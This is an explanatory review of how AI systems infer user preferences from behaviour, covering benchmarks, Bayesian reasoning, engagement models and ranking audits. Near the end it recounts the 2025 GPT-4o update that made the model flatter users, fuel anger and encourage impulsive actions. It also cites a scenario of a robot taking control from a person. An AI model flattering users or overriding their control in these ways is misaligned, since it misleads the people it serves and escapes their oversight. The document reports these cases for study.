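An omission doesn't count as evidence. Neither does a meat dish when the outsider asked for meat, because the request determined that choice. The outsider accepts a hypothesis only if it rests on a visible choice and nothing contradicts it. If it rests only on a recommendation, a second response must also support it. Repeating the restaurant request can provide that support, but some detail of the request may explain both answers. A request about catering is a stronger test because it involves a different decision.

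The experiments suggest that choosing informative tasks matters more than applying a strict acceptance rule. Li and colleagues scored the attack from 0 to 1, giving credit for finding stored information and for avoiding wrong claims. The attack scored 0.65 with about 15 follow-up requests chosen to settle open questions, but 0.28 with a fixed sequence of about the same length. Dropping the acceptance rule lowered the score only to 0.61, although the share of correct claims fell from 63% to 55%.

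Two parts of the rule are too rigid for human behaviour. In the main experiments, the agent ran on settings that reduce random variation, so one contradictory choice was fairly strong evidence against a preference. People are less consistent. A user who prefers short emails will sometimes want a long one, which should make the preference less likely but not rule it out. A user's silence can also be evidence if they knew they could ask for something different. The rule's treatment of settled choices applies well to people. If a user asks for a two-line summary because their manager wants two lines, the request is evidence of the manager's preference.

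### Stable differences between situations

The averages Epstein used to defend stable traits can hide a different kind of stability. In 1995 Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued that a person's behaviour may vary between situations and still be predictable, because the differences themselves form a lasting pattern. Two children could have the same average level of aggression even if one becomes aggressive when teased by other children but not when warned by an adult, and the other does the reverse.

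*Beyond Static Profiles*, by Gao, Huang and colleagues, draws a related distinction for AI assistants between stable preferences, which hold regardless of context, and situational ones, which depend on context and can conflict.

A user who shortens emails but not explanations may prefer brevity only in some situations. A learner could use any of three methods to estimate how often the user wants shorter text.

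| Method | Emails | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Use each context's own record | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Partial pooling | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Merge all ten tasks | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Keeping separate records for emails and explanations gives an estimate of zero for explanations, which implies that the user will never ask for a shorter explanation. Five explanations are too few to establish that. Merging the records gives a rate of 0.38, which is far too low for the emails and too high for the explanations.

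Partial pooling keeps the contexts separate but draws each estimate towards a shared average. It starts from an assumption about how request rates vary between contexts. Here that is a Beta(2, 4) distribution, which has the same effect as adding six earlier tasks to each context, two of them with a request. The estimate is:

(2 + requests) / (6 + tasks)

This gives estimates of 0.55 (6/11) for emails and 0.18 (2/11) for explanations. The merged estimate in the table uses the same starting distribution once for all ten tasks, giving 0.38 (6/16). More data weakens the pull towards the shared average of one third. With requests in 40 of 50 emails and none of 50 explanations, the estimates would be 0.75 and 0.04.

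The learner can also check whether emails and explanations need separate rates. Under the same starting distribution, the user's record is about 5.3 times as likely with separate rates as with a shared one. If the same four requests had been split three and one, the ratio would have been only about 1.3, and the learner would have had little reason to treat the contexts differently.

The starting distribution should come from data where possible. If most users behave much the same with emails as with explanations, the pull should be stronger. *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea with neural networks. It learns a list of traits from all users together and uses each user's past choices between pairs of responses to select traits from that list. It combines those traits with the details of the current situation to predict what the user will prefer. Its predictions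 for a user with little history can therefore draw on what it has learned from others. It predicted preferences better than earlier methods, with notable gains in difficult cases where the situation had changed.

### Scope as the conclusion

The ten tasks support the conclusion that this user prefers short emails, but not that the user prefers short answers in general. Even the conclusion about emails may be too broad if all five went to colleagues, since the user might write to a landlord differently. For a first email to a landlord, a learner has to guess, and 0.55 is a more sensible starting point than the 0.18 for explanations.

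Applying a preference too widely can do more harm than making a few explanations too short. A user who wanted shorter emails, for example, could end up with worse advice about insurance. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested models on twenty choices that depend on the user's own priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. A good answer sets out the trade-off. With neutral notes in memory, the models decided for the user without setting out the trade-off in 0% to 3% of answers. With a stored preference for short answers, they did so in 3% to 38% of answers, depending on the model.

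The written memory also has to preserve the scope of a preference. *HabitusMem* (2026) tests this with 90 constructed cases. One model reads a user's history and writes a memory, and another answers a question from the memory alone. Within each small set, the cases differ in one detail of the history. That detail is whether the user bought something for themselves or as a gift, whether a preference always applies or only under some condition, or whether the user still holds it. If the memory omits the detail, the second model cannot tell the cases apart.

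Recording the scope of a preference also prevents false conflicts. Shi (2026) warns in *Weaver* that systems easily conflate preferences expressed under different conditions, and looks for conflicts among statements that belong to the same time and situation. By that standard, "keep emails short" and "explain this fully" need not conflict.

### A test of contextual preferences

Kim and colleagues built CUPID to test whether language models can match a preference to its context. It has 756 histories, each with eight past sessions between a simulated user and an assistant, followed by a new request. In each session, the user's opening request names one person, place, tool or other factor. The user reveals the preference tied to that factor only through feedback, which continues until an answer fully satisfies them. The model has to infer which preference applies to the new request.

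The histories are divided equally among three types. In the consistent type, at least one earlier session has the same factor and preference as the new request. The contrastive type adds a session where a different factor goes with the opposite preference. The changing type adds an earlier session where the user held the opposite preference about the same factor.

To score the models, GPT-4o splits the true and inferred preferences into short checklists and compares them. Precision measures how much of the inferred preference matches the true one, and recall measures how much of the true preference the model found. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, as percentages for five of the ten models. For the last column, the models received only the sessions that involved the same preference as the new request.

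| Model | All | Consistent | Contrastive | Changing | Relevant sessions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.8 | 58.6 | 54.1 | 54.5 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 48.5 | 47.4 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 49.2 | 48.3 | 46.4 | 52.9 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4o | 43.0 | 42.2 | 38.3 | 48.4 | 65.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.6 | 23.8 | 24.7 | 37.4 | 52.5 |

These models all date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, but the pattern of their errors is more useful. Removing the irrelevant sessions raised most scores by 20 to 30 points, so much of the difficulty lay in finding the right context. Kim and colleagues read 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers and found that 86% used a preference from the wrong context. Following a preference was much easier than inferring one. When told what the user wanted, nine of the ten models wrote responses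 that averaged at least 8.7 out of 10 for fit.

Kim and colleagues expected models to have the most difficulty with changed preferences, but most models did best on them. This is probably because the models relied heavily on the latest sessions, where the current preference tends to appear after a change. The same reliance would lead to errors if the latest session was an exception.

CUPID is easier than ordinary use in some ways, because its users state the relevant factor each time and only one factor matters per session. Real users seldom mention that they write differently for a particular co-author, such as Dr. Chen, so a learner may have to discover from their edits that the co-author matters at all.

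### Exceptions and changes

When a user who prefers short emails asks for a longer one, they may be making an exception or may have changed their mind. The request looks the same in both cases. If users who still prefer short emails ask for a longer draft in 5% of email tasks, and users whose preference has changed do so in 50%, each such request multiplies the odds of a change by 10.

| Requests for longer emails, in a row | If a change was 2% likely beforehand | If a change was 10% likely beforehand |
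|---|---|---|
| One | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Two | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Three | 0.95 | 0.99 |

If a user who usually asks for short emails requests a long one, and there is no other reason to expect a change, the request is probably an exception. Three such requests in a row probably mean the user's preference has changed. This assumes the requests are independent, whereas three long emails about one disputed invoice may have a single cause. A long email is also little evidence of a changed preference when there is an obvious reason for its length, such as being a formal complaint.

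A preference still holds after an exception to it. *PairPref* (2026) tests whether assistants can handle exceptions by pairing the same preference and request with two situations, one in which the preference should guide the answer and one in which the assistant should set it aside. A change in preference can also be limited to one setting. In the staged events of *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), the user states a new rule for one setting and nothing changes in the others, so an assistant that responds by revising the user's whole profile has overreacted.

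Recency weighting is a simple way to follow changes in behaviour by giving older observations less weight, for example by halving an observation's weight for every two emails since then. If a user asks for a shorter draft in five emails and then not in the next three, the estimated request rate is 0.63 with equal weights and 0.31 with the halving rule, which is closer to the recent behaviour. But the rule overreacts to exceptions. If the user asks in seven emails and then not in the eighth, the estimate drops to 0.69, compared with 0.88 with equal weights.

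Change detection instead keeps old observations at full weight until there is strong evidence of a break, as in the table of long emails, and then starts a new estimate. It reacts more slowly to a real change, but a single odd email distorts the estimate less. Either method can mistake a change of context for a change in preference. If a user wants short emails at work and long ones to friends at weekends, a learner that ignores the audience may infer that the preference has changed every weekend.

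A system can adapt quickly to a changed preference if the possible preferences are listed in advance, though most users' new preferences won't be. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) describes a tutoring assistant that has a separately trained component for each preference and switches between them according to the student's feedback. In one test, the student's preference reversed partway through a lesson. When the assistant switched to the right component, it did so an average of 0.65 turns after the earliest possible moment.

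A remark can also be more recent than the preference it mentions. In an example from *When Context Changes* (2026), a user switches from visual learning to reading and later mentions having previously chosen visual learning. The paper found that moving such a remark closer to the question raised the share of outdated answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers with the remark in either position.

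### Changes that follow from events

An event can be the first sign that a preference has changed. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026) compared survey answers from before and after a 2009 earthquake in Italy, measuring patience by how people valued later rewards against earlier ones. People interviewed within weeks after the earthquake reported less patience than people interviewed earlier that year, and the affected group was still less patient in 2011 and 2013. A system that discounted old evidence only gradually would have overestimated their patience for a long time.

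Most events in people's lives have smaller effects. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named an experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, before it and two weeks later. In 17.5% of the 470 events with complete ratings, two to five of the six preferences moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may be ordinary inconsistency in people's ratings, and the study covers planned events, not disasters. Still, it suggests that a learner should treat a change in preferences as more likely after an event, but not certain.

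The researchers then generated six-month chat histories for 360 simulated users. In one history, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and from then on prefers direct frameworks. The conversation about the event doesn't state the new preference, although later conversations may express it. Each of the benchmark's 4,245 questions offers five responses, and when a preference has changed, one of them fits the old preference.

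The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time, and ten did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. Scores below chance are possible because the researchers kept only questions that all five models in a screening panel, some of them also among the 25, got wrong without seeing the history. On questions about changed preferences, 29.2% of wrong answers matched the old preference, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. Accuracy was only 2.7 points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones, so failure to update explains only part of the models' poor performance.

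A smaller test gives clearer evidence of the failure. For 200 questions about changed preferences, the researchers kept only the relevant conversations in the history. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. People do seem able to infer the new preferences from the events. Given the old preference and the user's account of the event, at least two of three people picked the intended new preference for 87% of the 60 items they checked.

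Searching the history for relevant passages made the results worse. A keyword search found the conversation about the event for 18.5% of questions, slightly less often than picking passages at random would, because the conversation and the question tend to use different words. For example, a user might mention a promotion, and a later question might ask whether it is better to be respected or liked.

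Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), a commentary written by an AI model, reports that another 2026 study found a much larger failure. The study gave nine models 27,720 items. They were almost perfect when the user stated a change outright, but right only 2.2% to 13.3% of the time when an event implied it. People scored 93.3%. Extra computing time for reasoning didn't solve the problem. Some models correctly worked out what the event meant for the user but were no more likely than the others to choose the matching answer.

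Much of the failure depended on how the researchers presented the task. Barlark reports that accuracy rose by 52 points when the exchange looked like an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation, but the models then overrode preferences users had explicitly stated. The HorizonBench survey suggests that fewer than one event in five changes the preferences connected with it. If so, an assistant that revises its view of the user after every event will often discard preferences the user still has.

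## When consistent behaviour still misleads

People can do the same thing every day for years without wanting to. Suppose a user would like to watch 30 minutes of video each evening. Autoplay and tiredness keep them watching for another 40 minutes on average, and their viewing also varies from day to day by about 30 minutes in either direction. The site estimates how much they want to watch by averaging their evenings. The typical error of its estimate, in minutes, is:

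typical error = √(40² + 30² / number of evenings)

| Evenings | Error from daily variation | Error from autoplay and tiredness | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 9 | 10 | 40 | 41 |
| 100 | 3 | 40 | 40 |

Daily variation causes random error in the average, which shrinks as the site records more evenings. The extra 40 minutes are a systematic error, which averaging doesn't remove because it pushes every evening in the same direction. If the first evening lasts 70 minutes, the site's data show only that the user probably wants between 10 and 130 minutes. After 100 evenings with an average of 70, the range narrows to between 64 and 76 minutes, which excludes the right answer of about 30.

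Other lasting causes have the same effect. One user may ask for short answers out of a habit formed when an older version of the assistant rambled. Another may wrongly believe that long answers use up a monthly allowance. A third may prefer diagrams but always choose short text over long text because the app offers only text. If they all do this in emails and explanations, on a phone and at a desk, Kelley's comparisons would suggest a general preference for short text.

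Allowing for such users limits how much evidence repeated requests can add. In the short-answer example, users with the preference ask for a shorter answer in 40% of sessions and other users in 20%. Suppose one in twenty of those other users has the false belief about the allowance and also asks in 40% of sessions. Without these users, ten requests in ten unrelated sessions would have a likelihood ratio of 1,024. With them, the ratio is just under 20, and further requests can't raise it past 20. The probability of the preference therefore never passes 0.90, whereas a learner that ignored false beliefs would soon be almost certain of the preference.

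### Differences that people don't notice

Inattention can also distort choices in a consistent direction. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) points out that people may split evenly between two answers because they are equally good, or because one contains a serious mistake that few people notice. A learner that sees only the choices would treat both cases as indifference.

Xing adds attention and defaults to the usual model of choice:

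log odds of choosing the first answer = default + attention × difference in value

The default covers influences unrelated to value, such as the order of the answers. In one of Xing's examples, answer A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, and there are no defaults. People pay more attention to some pairs than to others. The percentages below follow from one version of the example.

| Pair | Difference in value | Attention | Share choosing the better answer |
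|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% |

In one example, people compare answers A, B and C in pairs. A is the best and C is the worst. In each pair, most people choose the better answer, but the standard method, which gives each answer a single score, ranks B above A. With 100 comparisons of each pair, B wins 128 times and A wins 120, because C's faults are easy to see beside B and hard to see beside A. Collecting a million comparisons would give the same ranking.

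Votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two AI models, contain patterns that no single set of scores can reproduce. Xing treats these patterns as a sign of uneven attention, though voters with different tastes could also produce them.

Xing also proves that choices alone can't separate value, attention and defaults. For any set of values, however wrong, some set of defaults makes the model match the choices exactly.

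### Many explanations for the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a similar result for behaviour in general. They assume an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation, which is far more than any log could contain. They describe the person with a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives each action a number for how much the person wants it. The planner is the person's way of deciding, including any biases and mistakes, and it turns the reward function into behaviour. The observer has to work out both from the behaviour.

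The first step of the argument is that any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is free to vary. Take a user who lets the next video play at midnight:

| What the user wants | How the user decides |
|---|---|
| To keep watching | Does what they most want |
| To stop | Gives in to whatever is on the screen |
| To stop | Always does what they least want |
| Nothing in particular | Lets the next video play out of habit |

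All four explanations predict that the next video plays, so watching the user on more nights can't distinguish them. But the site should leave autoplay on if the user wants to keep watching and turn it off if they want to stop. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever an observer does to help, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes it a serious mistake. The loss compared with the best action would be at least half of the largest loss possible.

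The second step asks whether simplicity can pick out the right explanation. Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits their data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Three absurd explanations turn out to be very short:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply lists what they do.
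- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always takes the action they most want.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always takes the action they least want.

Any explanation of a person's behaviour must be able to generate a description of that behaviour. An unrealistic explanation may need little more than that, but a realistic one also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. For example, people's offers for goods change after they think about the last digits of their social security number. An explanation of this bias would have to include its size and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

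The last step reverses a realistic explanation of the person's behaviour. The reversed version turns every want into its opposite and assumes the person chooses whatever they want least. The predicted behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer the original. An assistant that adopted the reversed explanation would work against everything the person wants.

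The first step has a one-line proof, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is, but Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that realistic explanations are longer. Real wants and biases produce people's behaviour, so the shortest program for that behaviour might include them. Even then, the reversed explanation would be almost as short.

### What can narrow the explanations

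People judge what others want all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about wants and mistakes that they did not learn from observation alone. Hardly anyone, for instance, would seriously consider that a user always does what they least want. One way to address the problem is to build such assumptions into the learner. The donut-shop model of Evans and colleagues could infer a preference for the cafe because its designers had included a particular kind of temptation.

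Economists make similar assumptions when they study choices over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour alone does not determine a person's rewards, beliefs and patience, but fixing one of these can help identify another. For example, if researchers assume that a player serving in a game gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, they can infer the player's beliefs from their choices. Researchers can also assume that people's beliefs are accurate and infer what they want. Under this assumption, they would wrongly conclude that the user who is mistaken about the monthly allowance prefers short answers.

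Another reply is to observe people in more varied situations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists extra environments as one way to narrow down the possible reward functions. If a site turns off autoplay for a week and the user stops after 30 minutes, most people would conclude that the user hadn't wanted the other 40 minutes. But this assumes that people choose better when they have to press a button to keep watching. The new data would also fit a user who always does what they least want.

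Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player who has a strong hand and calls a bet from an opponent who has been playing very confidently. She may want the money and be judging her chances by her cards, or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win and expect him to win because he seems confident. The same call is consistent with opposite preferences. Watching how she plays when she knows his cards would show in practice which preference she has, but only to an observer who already assumes a good deal about how people think.

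The learner could also ask people what they want. Their answers, called stated preferences, can correct for errors in the behaviour from which revealed preferences are inferred. But answering is also behaviour, so interpreting the answers requires assumptions too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

### An impulsive and a reflective self

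*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares online content to a bowl of potato chips at a party. If a guest empties the bowl, the host may refill it, even though the guest hoped the host would move it. The paper models a platform that aims only to make its users happy but can see only how much they use it, so any harm in the model comes from misreading users rather than from pursuing profit.

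Each user in the model has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the current item. With probability p the item hooks it, and the user goes on to the next item without making a decision. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value of v from each item until it loses interest, which happens after each item with probability 1 − q. Each item also costs W, the value of what the user could have done instead. The expected results of a visit are:

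items watched = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

welfare = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

In both formulas, the first part covers the items the reflective self wants. The second covers the items the user watches after that self has lost interest. These extra items lengthen the visit but reduce welfare. The reflective self also decides whether to visit, and stays away if it expects negative welfare.

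The table uses invented values of q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self | Items watched | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

As the content becomes harder to put down, use rises by half while the user's welfare falls to zero, and then the user abruptly leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p, which measures how hard the content is to put down, varies, the value that maximizes use always leaves the user with zero welfare.

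Better content can lengthen visits too. If nothing hooks the impulsive self but the reflective self stays interested for 13 items instead of 10, welfare rises to 6.5. The platform would also see 13 items when p is 0.75 and welfare is only 2, so it can't distinguish the two cases by the length of the visit.

Engagement, meaning how much people use a platform, can still be a good guide to welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximizing it gives nearly the best welfare if no content is very hard to put down and all of it has about the same value. Differences in value matter even for users who never act on impulse. If the time spent on each item is worth 1 to the user, a visit of 20 items worth 1.1 each gives a welfare of 2, while a shorter visit of 10 items worth 1.5 each gives 5.

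In the model, the reflective self decides whether to visit, so return visits are more informative than visit length. A platform should worry if visits get longer while fewer people come back. If many users leave as soon as the app suggests a break, the impulsive self was probably keeping them there. A platform can also ask users how long they want to spend and compare their answers with how long they stay.

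These results are theoretical, and they depend on treating the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. The model also assumes users can predict fairly well what a visit will be worth to them.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Twitter's ranking gave users what they said they wanted. The ranking ordered tweets mainly by predicted engagement, such as replying, retweeting or spending at least two minutes on a tweet.

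In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 US adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed, to separate the effect of the ranking from people's choice of whom to follow. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see others like it and answered questions about its emotions and politics.

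The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the latest ones, in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers normally vary.

| Participants' answers | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
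| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with the latest tweets first. Yet participants preferred the ranked tweets only slightly overall, less than the extra time would suggest, and they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the latest ones. Engagement and stated preferences therefore conflicted mostly over political tweets.

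Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted, out of about twenty. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking. However, it was less partisan mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same.

The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and rating twenty tweets in a row is unlike ordinary scrolling. The audit also measured reactions at one point in time, so it can't show whether people would have been happier after months of a different ranking.

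Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar conflict after Twitter became X. They studied 715 US users in September and October 2024, using a language model to label the values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with the values participants said they held. Participants' stated values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values the ranking promoted.

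Part of the reason may be that different kinds of engagement have different biases. The values in posts that people liked or reposted matched their own fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans, probably because people often reply to disagree. According to Epstein and colleagues, X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Giving replies less weight might therefore bring the ranking closer to users' values without surveys. The evidence about replies is thin, though, because they made up only 6.8% of the engagement recorded, and the analysis covered 961 actions.

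### The case for trusting behaviour

Economists often trust choices more than statements. Milli and colleagues note that what people say may not predict what they do, and that survey participants may give the answers they think researchers want.

Stated preferences can also describe the person someone would like to be. Suppose 90% of people who would enjoy more documentaries say they want more, but so do 60% of everyone else, because it sounds like a good thing to want. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5. If a user says this and then watches comedies every evening, they may be giving in to temptation, or they may enjoy comedies and be right to relax after work. We can't use the two-selves model to decide between these explanations, because it assumes that the reflective self is right.

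A site that hides the comedies for the user's own good is paternalistic because it replaces the user's judgement with its own. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an extreme version of this danger, in which a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from them and might even change what they appear to want into something easier to satisfy. The mere possibility of systematic error is therefore a poor reason to override what a particular user does. Almost any choice could be a mistake under some theory of how that user decides.

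Some behaviour is better evidence of a mistake because users have had time to think about it. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of users adding breaks to their own feeds. If more users do this as a platform pushes for engagement, the platform is probably keeping people longer than they want to stay. What users say can also predict what they do later. Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that using survey answers in rankings can make users more likely to keep coming back.

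### Thumbs-up ratings and flattery in GPT-4o

Even explicit feedback from millions of users can be biased in the same way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. The April 2025 update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Other changes involved memory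 and more recent data, so the ratings were probably only one of several causes.

More ratings wouldn't have helped. Suppose users would prefer frank answers on reflection, but 60% of ratings for frank answers are thumbs-up, compared with 63% for flattering ones. With 100 ratings of each kind, chance alone often produces a three-point gap, so a learner should draw no conclusion. With a million of each, chance would not plausibly explain the gap, and the learner would be almost certain that flattery is better.

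OpenAI's checks before release had some of the same bias. In a small trial, thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers and usage patterns suggested that users liked the new model. OpenAI's other evaluations also generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

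OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it within three days. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI did not promise to stop using the data, but it committed to testing for sycophancy before releases and to letting concerns from hands-on testing block a release even when user trials look good.

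## How AI assistants infer preferences from behaviour, and how well

A thumbs rating applies to a whole answer, so it seldom shows what the user liked or disliked about it. The user's next action is often more specific. They may rephrase the request, correct or edit the answer, use it unchanged or stop replying. But each of these actions has more than one possible cause.

| What the user does | What it may show | A common rival cause |
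|---|---|---|
| Rephrases the request | The answer had the wrong form or length | The first request was unclear |
| Corrects the answer | The user wants such tasks done differently | The answer contained a factual mistake |
| Edits the text before using it | The user prefers the new wording | The recipient expects that wording |
| Uses the answer unchanged | The answer suited the user | It was good enough, or time was short |
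| Stops replying | The answer was no use | The user had what they needed |

An edit is often the most useful of these signals because it shows both the version the user turned down and the one they wanted. If a user changes "Dear Ms Okafor" to "Hi Ada" before sending an email, the assistant can compare the two greetings. A rephrased request shows only that something went wrong, and the fault may lie in the original request. The edit still doesn't show how widely the preference applies, since the user may be informal only with Ada.

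Using an answer unchanged is weaker evidence. In an invented example, users who like long answers use one without comment 90% of the time, and users who would prefer a shorter one do so 70% of the time because shortening it isn't worth the trouble. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.3.

Silence is just as hard to interpret. *Why Bother Me Again?*, which tests whether assistants learn how a user wants to be helped, cites a study of an AI agent that checked in with people twice a day. In about a third of the conversations, the person didn't answer the agent's last message. Some people may have found that message unwelcome, but others may have thought it needed no reply.

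### How people write and how they react

An assistant might also infer that a user who sends long messages wants long answers, but people don't always want others to talk to them the way they talk.

*Why Bother Me Again?* built four simulated users from characters in the television comedies *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, and inferred from the scripts how each character would want an assistant to behave. When a character's own style conflicted with their reactions to other people's style, the reactions took precedence. Only reactions to style counted, not disagreement with what someone said.

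One character from *The Office*, for example, gives long theatrical speeches at work. But when a subordinate starts giving a long answer to this character's question about the origins of a holiday, the character interrupts. The researchers therefore recorded a preference for short answers at work. They had also found a scene in which the character responds to a subordinate's report with a two-word order, but on review they set it aside because the report was already short and the order could have come from urgency. With only one reaction left as evidence, they lowered their confidence in the preference to medium.

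The rule makes sense because a reaction to someone else's answer is closer to what the assistant needs to predict. But the researchers used the rule to set the correct answers for their test and did not check whether it predicts what real users want.

Guessing preferences from a user's personality or background looks less promising. In the user studies the paper reviews, gender, age and job did not predict how formal people wanted a chatbot to be, and personality did not predict how long they wanted a voice assistant's replies to be. The kind of request often mattered more.

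### From clicks to preferences in PersonaMem-v3

Jiang and colleagues describe step by step how they turned raw behaviour into preferences for their benchmark, PersonaMem-v3. They began with 200 social-media histories containing more than a million events over 30 days. Each event records how a user responded to a post and the hashtags that describe it. Nearly 64% of the events are skips. The method then works as follows:

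1. For each like, dislike, long view or similar event, GPT-5.5 proposes up to three preferences that could explain it, and gives each an initial confidence score.
2. The system merges matching proposals from across the history and counts the events that support each one. An explicit event adds 1 point and an implicit event adds 0.5. Contradictory events weaken the claim.
3. A lasting preference needs a score of 20 if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit. A short-term interest needs only 3, because it has less time to gather support.
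4. The system discards claims that fall short. It also discards likes with an initial confidence below 0.75 and dislikes with one below 0.55.

Proposing three readings produces many wrong ones by design. A user who saves a video of a Slovenian beekeeper may be interested in bees, in Slovenia or in quiet films about rural life. If they later save videos about hives in Texas and Kenya but nothing else about Slovenia, that supports the first reading but not the second. The competing readings stay on the list until there is enough behaviour to choose between them.

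Implicit events earn half a point each, so it takes 100 of them to reach their threshold of 50, while 20 explicit events are enough to reach the explicit threshold of 20. Adding points resembles adding the logarithms of likelihood ratios, so we can compare the two requirements. If each explicit event had a ratio of 1.2, 20 independent ones would have a combined ratio of about 38. An implicit event worth half as much would have a ratio of about 1.1, and 100 independent ones would have a combined ratio of about 9,100. The higher threshold for implicit events therefore makes sense only if they are far from independent or share a systematic error, as they would if autoplay produced many of the views. Both seem likely on social media.

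Jiang and colleagues set these values empirically for their own data, so other systems can't simply copy them. A user with several thousand events a month can easily produce a hundred long views of posts on one subject, but someone who has fifty conversations with an assistant in that time could never reach the threshold. The score also counts supporting events without dividing by the number of chances to act, which favours subjects that the feed shows often.

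The method never infers a dislike from a single skip, but it treats many skips of similar posts within a short time as an explicit dislike. The number of skips required should depend on how often the user skips other posts. Someone who skips 64% of posts regardless of subject will skip all of three posts on a given subject 26% of the time, and all of ten about 1% of the time. When skips occur close together, hurry is also likely to be a shared cause. A user rushing through the feed skips beekeeping videos along with everything else, so the skips suggest a dislike only if the user was stopping for other posts.

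Jiang and colleagues also had the model infer deeper motives, such as a private worry about health. In these cases, the model had to consider whether a trend, a passing mood, curiosity, habitual scrolling or the platform's own choices explained the behaviour better. They added decoy preferences to catch the model agreeing too readily, and required at least fifteen supporting events for a claim that the user was strongly attached to a public figure.

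These safeguards can't show that the final preferences are right, because no real person confirmed them. To protect privacy, the source dataset pools the records of about ten people with similar interests and draws each history from the pool. GPT-5.5 then wrote the names, careers, conversations and sensitive life events. In an audit by GPT-5.5, the finished test questions passed 96.6% of quality checks. Claude Opus 4.8's verdicts matched GPT-5.5's in 89.1% of cases, but they could match even on a preference that none of the pooled people had.

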